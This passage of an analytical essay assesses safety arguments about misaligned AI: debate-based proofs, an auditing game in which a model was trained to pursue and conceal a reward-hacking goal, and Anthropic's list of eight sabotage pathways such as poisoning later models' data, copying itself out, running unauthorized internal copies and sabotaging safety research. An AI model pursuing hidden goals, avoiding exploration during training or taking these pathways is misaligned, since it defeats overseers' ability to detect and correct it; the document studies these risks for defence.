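2. An agent that plays this way is wrong in at most a small share ε of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
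4. So few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

In the fourth step, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a maximally competent adversary had chosen it, so they don't have to assume anything about the goals behind the remaining errors.

Suppose each run consists of 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are wrong, and producing a convincing but false paper takes ten wrong actions. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million contains ten or more. But if every tenth run contains ten errors and the others contain none, the average is still 0.1% and one paper in ten could be false. Limiting the average error rate is therefore not enough. Buhl and colleagues would also put each finished paper through repeated debates, and the resets are meant to stop errors from adding up across runs.

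For the argument to hold, the judges must also be reliable on the questions they decide, and small changes in the estimated probabilities must not change the final answer. The agent must also have explored its options during training, rather than avoiding successful strategies so that training wouldn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to guarantee this exploration, and call it a major gap. They also assume that the agent is only slightly superhuman, and conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

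Cryptography also rests on unproved assumptions, but many people have spent decades trying to break them. The evidence for debate is much thinner. According to Buhl and colleagues, experiments have found that debate improves accuracy when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but have not found the same improvement when the debaters have little or no such advantage. The sketch is still useful because it identifies the missing pieces precisely enough for researchers to work on them.

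### Building an adversary on purpose

Researchers can also train a model to have a bad goal, so that they don't have to guess about its goals. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 for an *auditing game*, in which some people hide a goal in a model and others try to find it.

Researchers first trained a language model on documents describing errors in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors it had seen only in the documents, which suggested it had learned a general goal of getting high scores.

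Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it had been trained. Three found the goal, using methods that included searching the training data, examining the model's internals and trying unusual prompts. The fourth team failed to find it; that team could send the model messages but had no access to its weights or training data.

Because the researchers chose the goal, they could check whether an audit had found it, which is impossible with a model whose goals are unknown. Three of the four audits succeeded, but four audits of one model are not enough to estimate how often audits find hidden goals in general.

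A model that became misaligned by accident might also behave differently. Anthropic reports that it took intensive additional training to stop the model in this game from readily confessing its goal, and treats this as some evidence that small departures from its normal training are unlikely to produce subtle or consistent misalignment. The evidence is reasonable but limited, since these experiments mostly used older and less capable models than Claude Opus 4.6. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the August version of this argument weak and adds that Anthropic had become less confident in the argument after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

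### Listing the pathways to harm

Another way to make the adversary concrete is to list what it would have to do. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the company's models from that summer and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 rates eight pathways to catastrophe by how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would be:

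| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work throughout safety research | high | low |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | low | high |
| Planting security holes for later models to use | low | high |
| Poisoning later models' training data | moderate | moderate |
| Copying itself out and operating independently | low | high |
| Running a lasting unauthorized copy inside the company | moderate | high |
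| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | varied | varied |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | high | moderate |

Anthropic uses these ratings to decide which evidence matters. If a model misbehaves often, it probably has consistent bad goals, which the alignment assessment should have detected. Complex actions require skills that the model seems to lack. Neither argument works well for an action that is both rare and simple, so Anthropic would need safeguards specific to that pathway. None of the pathways in the table clearly involves such actions, though the seventh could include some.

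The list helps most with a claim like the one about the coding agent, which belongs to the fifth pathway. It helps less with a claim about misaligned AI in general, because that requires showing that the list omits nothing important, as with the branches of an attack tree. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the argument for this claim amounts to having tried hard to think of other pathways.

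In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that ruling out eight pathways doesn't rule out the rest. The eight would be a fair sample only if Anthropic hadn't planned its defenses with them in mind. In March, however, METR had agreed that low risk from each of the same eight pathways would indicate a low overall risk of sabotage. METR was assessing Claude Opus 4.6, and Mowshowitz's objection gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable model has more ways to do harm that nobody thought to list.

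The definition of the threat matters as much as the number of pathways. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes. According to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes honest mistakes. He considers this too narrow because much of the harm in recent incidents at OpenAI was incidental. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The two ratings cover different models and use slightly different definitions of the threat, so the change is a poor measure of how much the danger grew.

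### An adversary that the defender makes

Unlike a bank defending against burglars, an AI company trains its own potential adversary. It can choose the training data, put the model in the same situation a thousand times, and examine its weights. This is a large advantage. In the auditing game, the only team that failed was the one without the weights and training data. The drawback is that the company may unknowingly train the model to pass its tests. It also wants the model to be highly capable, which makes it a more dangerous adversary. On balance, training the adversary helps the company defend against it, provided that the company keeps some tests out of training.

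Outsiders get less of this advantage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers expected later reviews to have different terms.

Rapid changes in ability mostly hurt the defender. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Claude Opus 4.5 for the older model's good record to count in its favor. METR had seen private information about the changes in training and thought they might be too large for that record to provide strong assurance. Each new model therefore needs new evidence. A given version is easier to specify than an employee in one respect, because its weights stay the same unless somebody retrains it, whereas an honest employee's motives can change if they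 run into debt. A claim about one version can therefore keep describing the same adversary, as long as its tools and instructions don't change.

Copies of a model share its flaws, which makes prevention harder, as it does for replicas that run the same software. But shared flaws can also make misalignment easier to fix. A company that catches one copy misbehaving can investigate and retrain the model behind every copy, whereas catching one dishonest employee reveals little about the others. The company still has to catch the first copy, though, and if all the copies share whatever kept the first harmful attempt hidden, 100 attempts may be no more likely to be detected than one.
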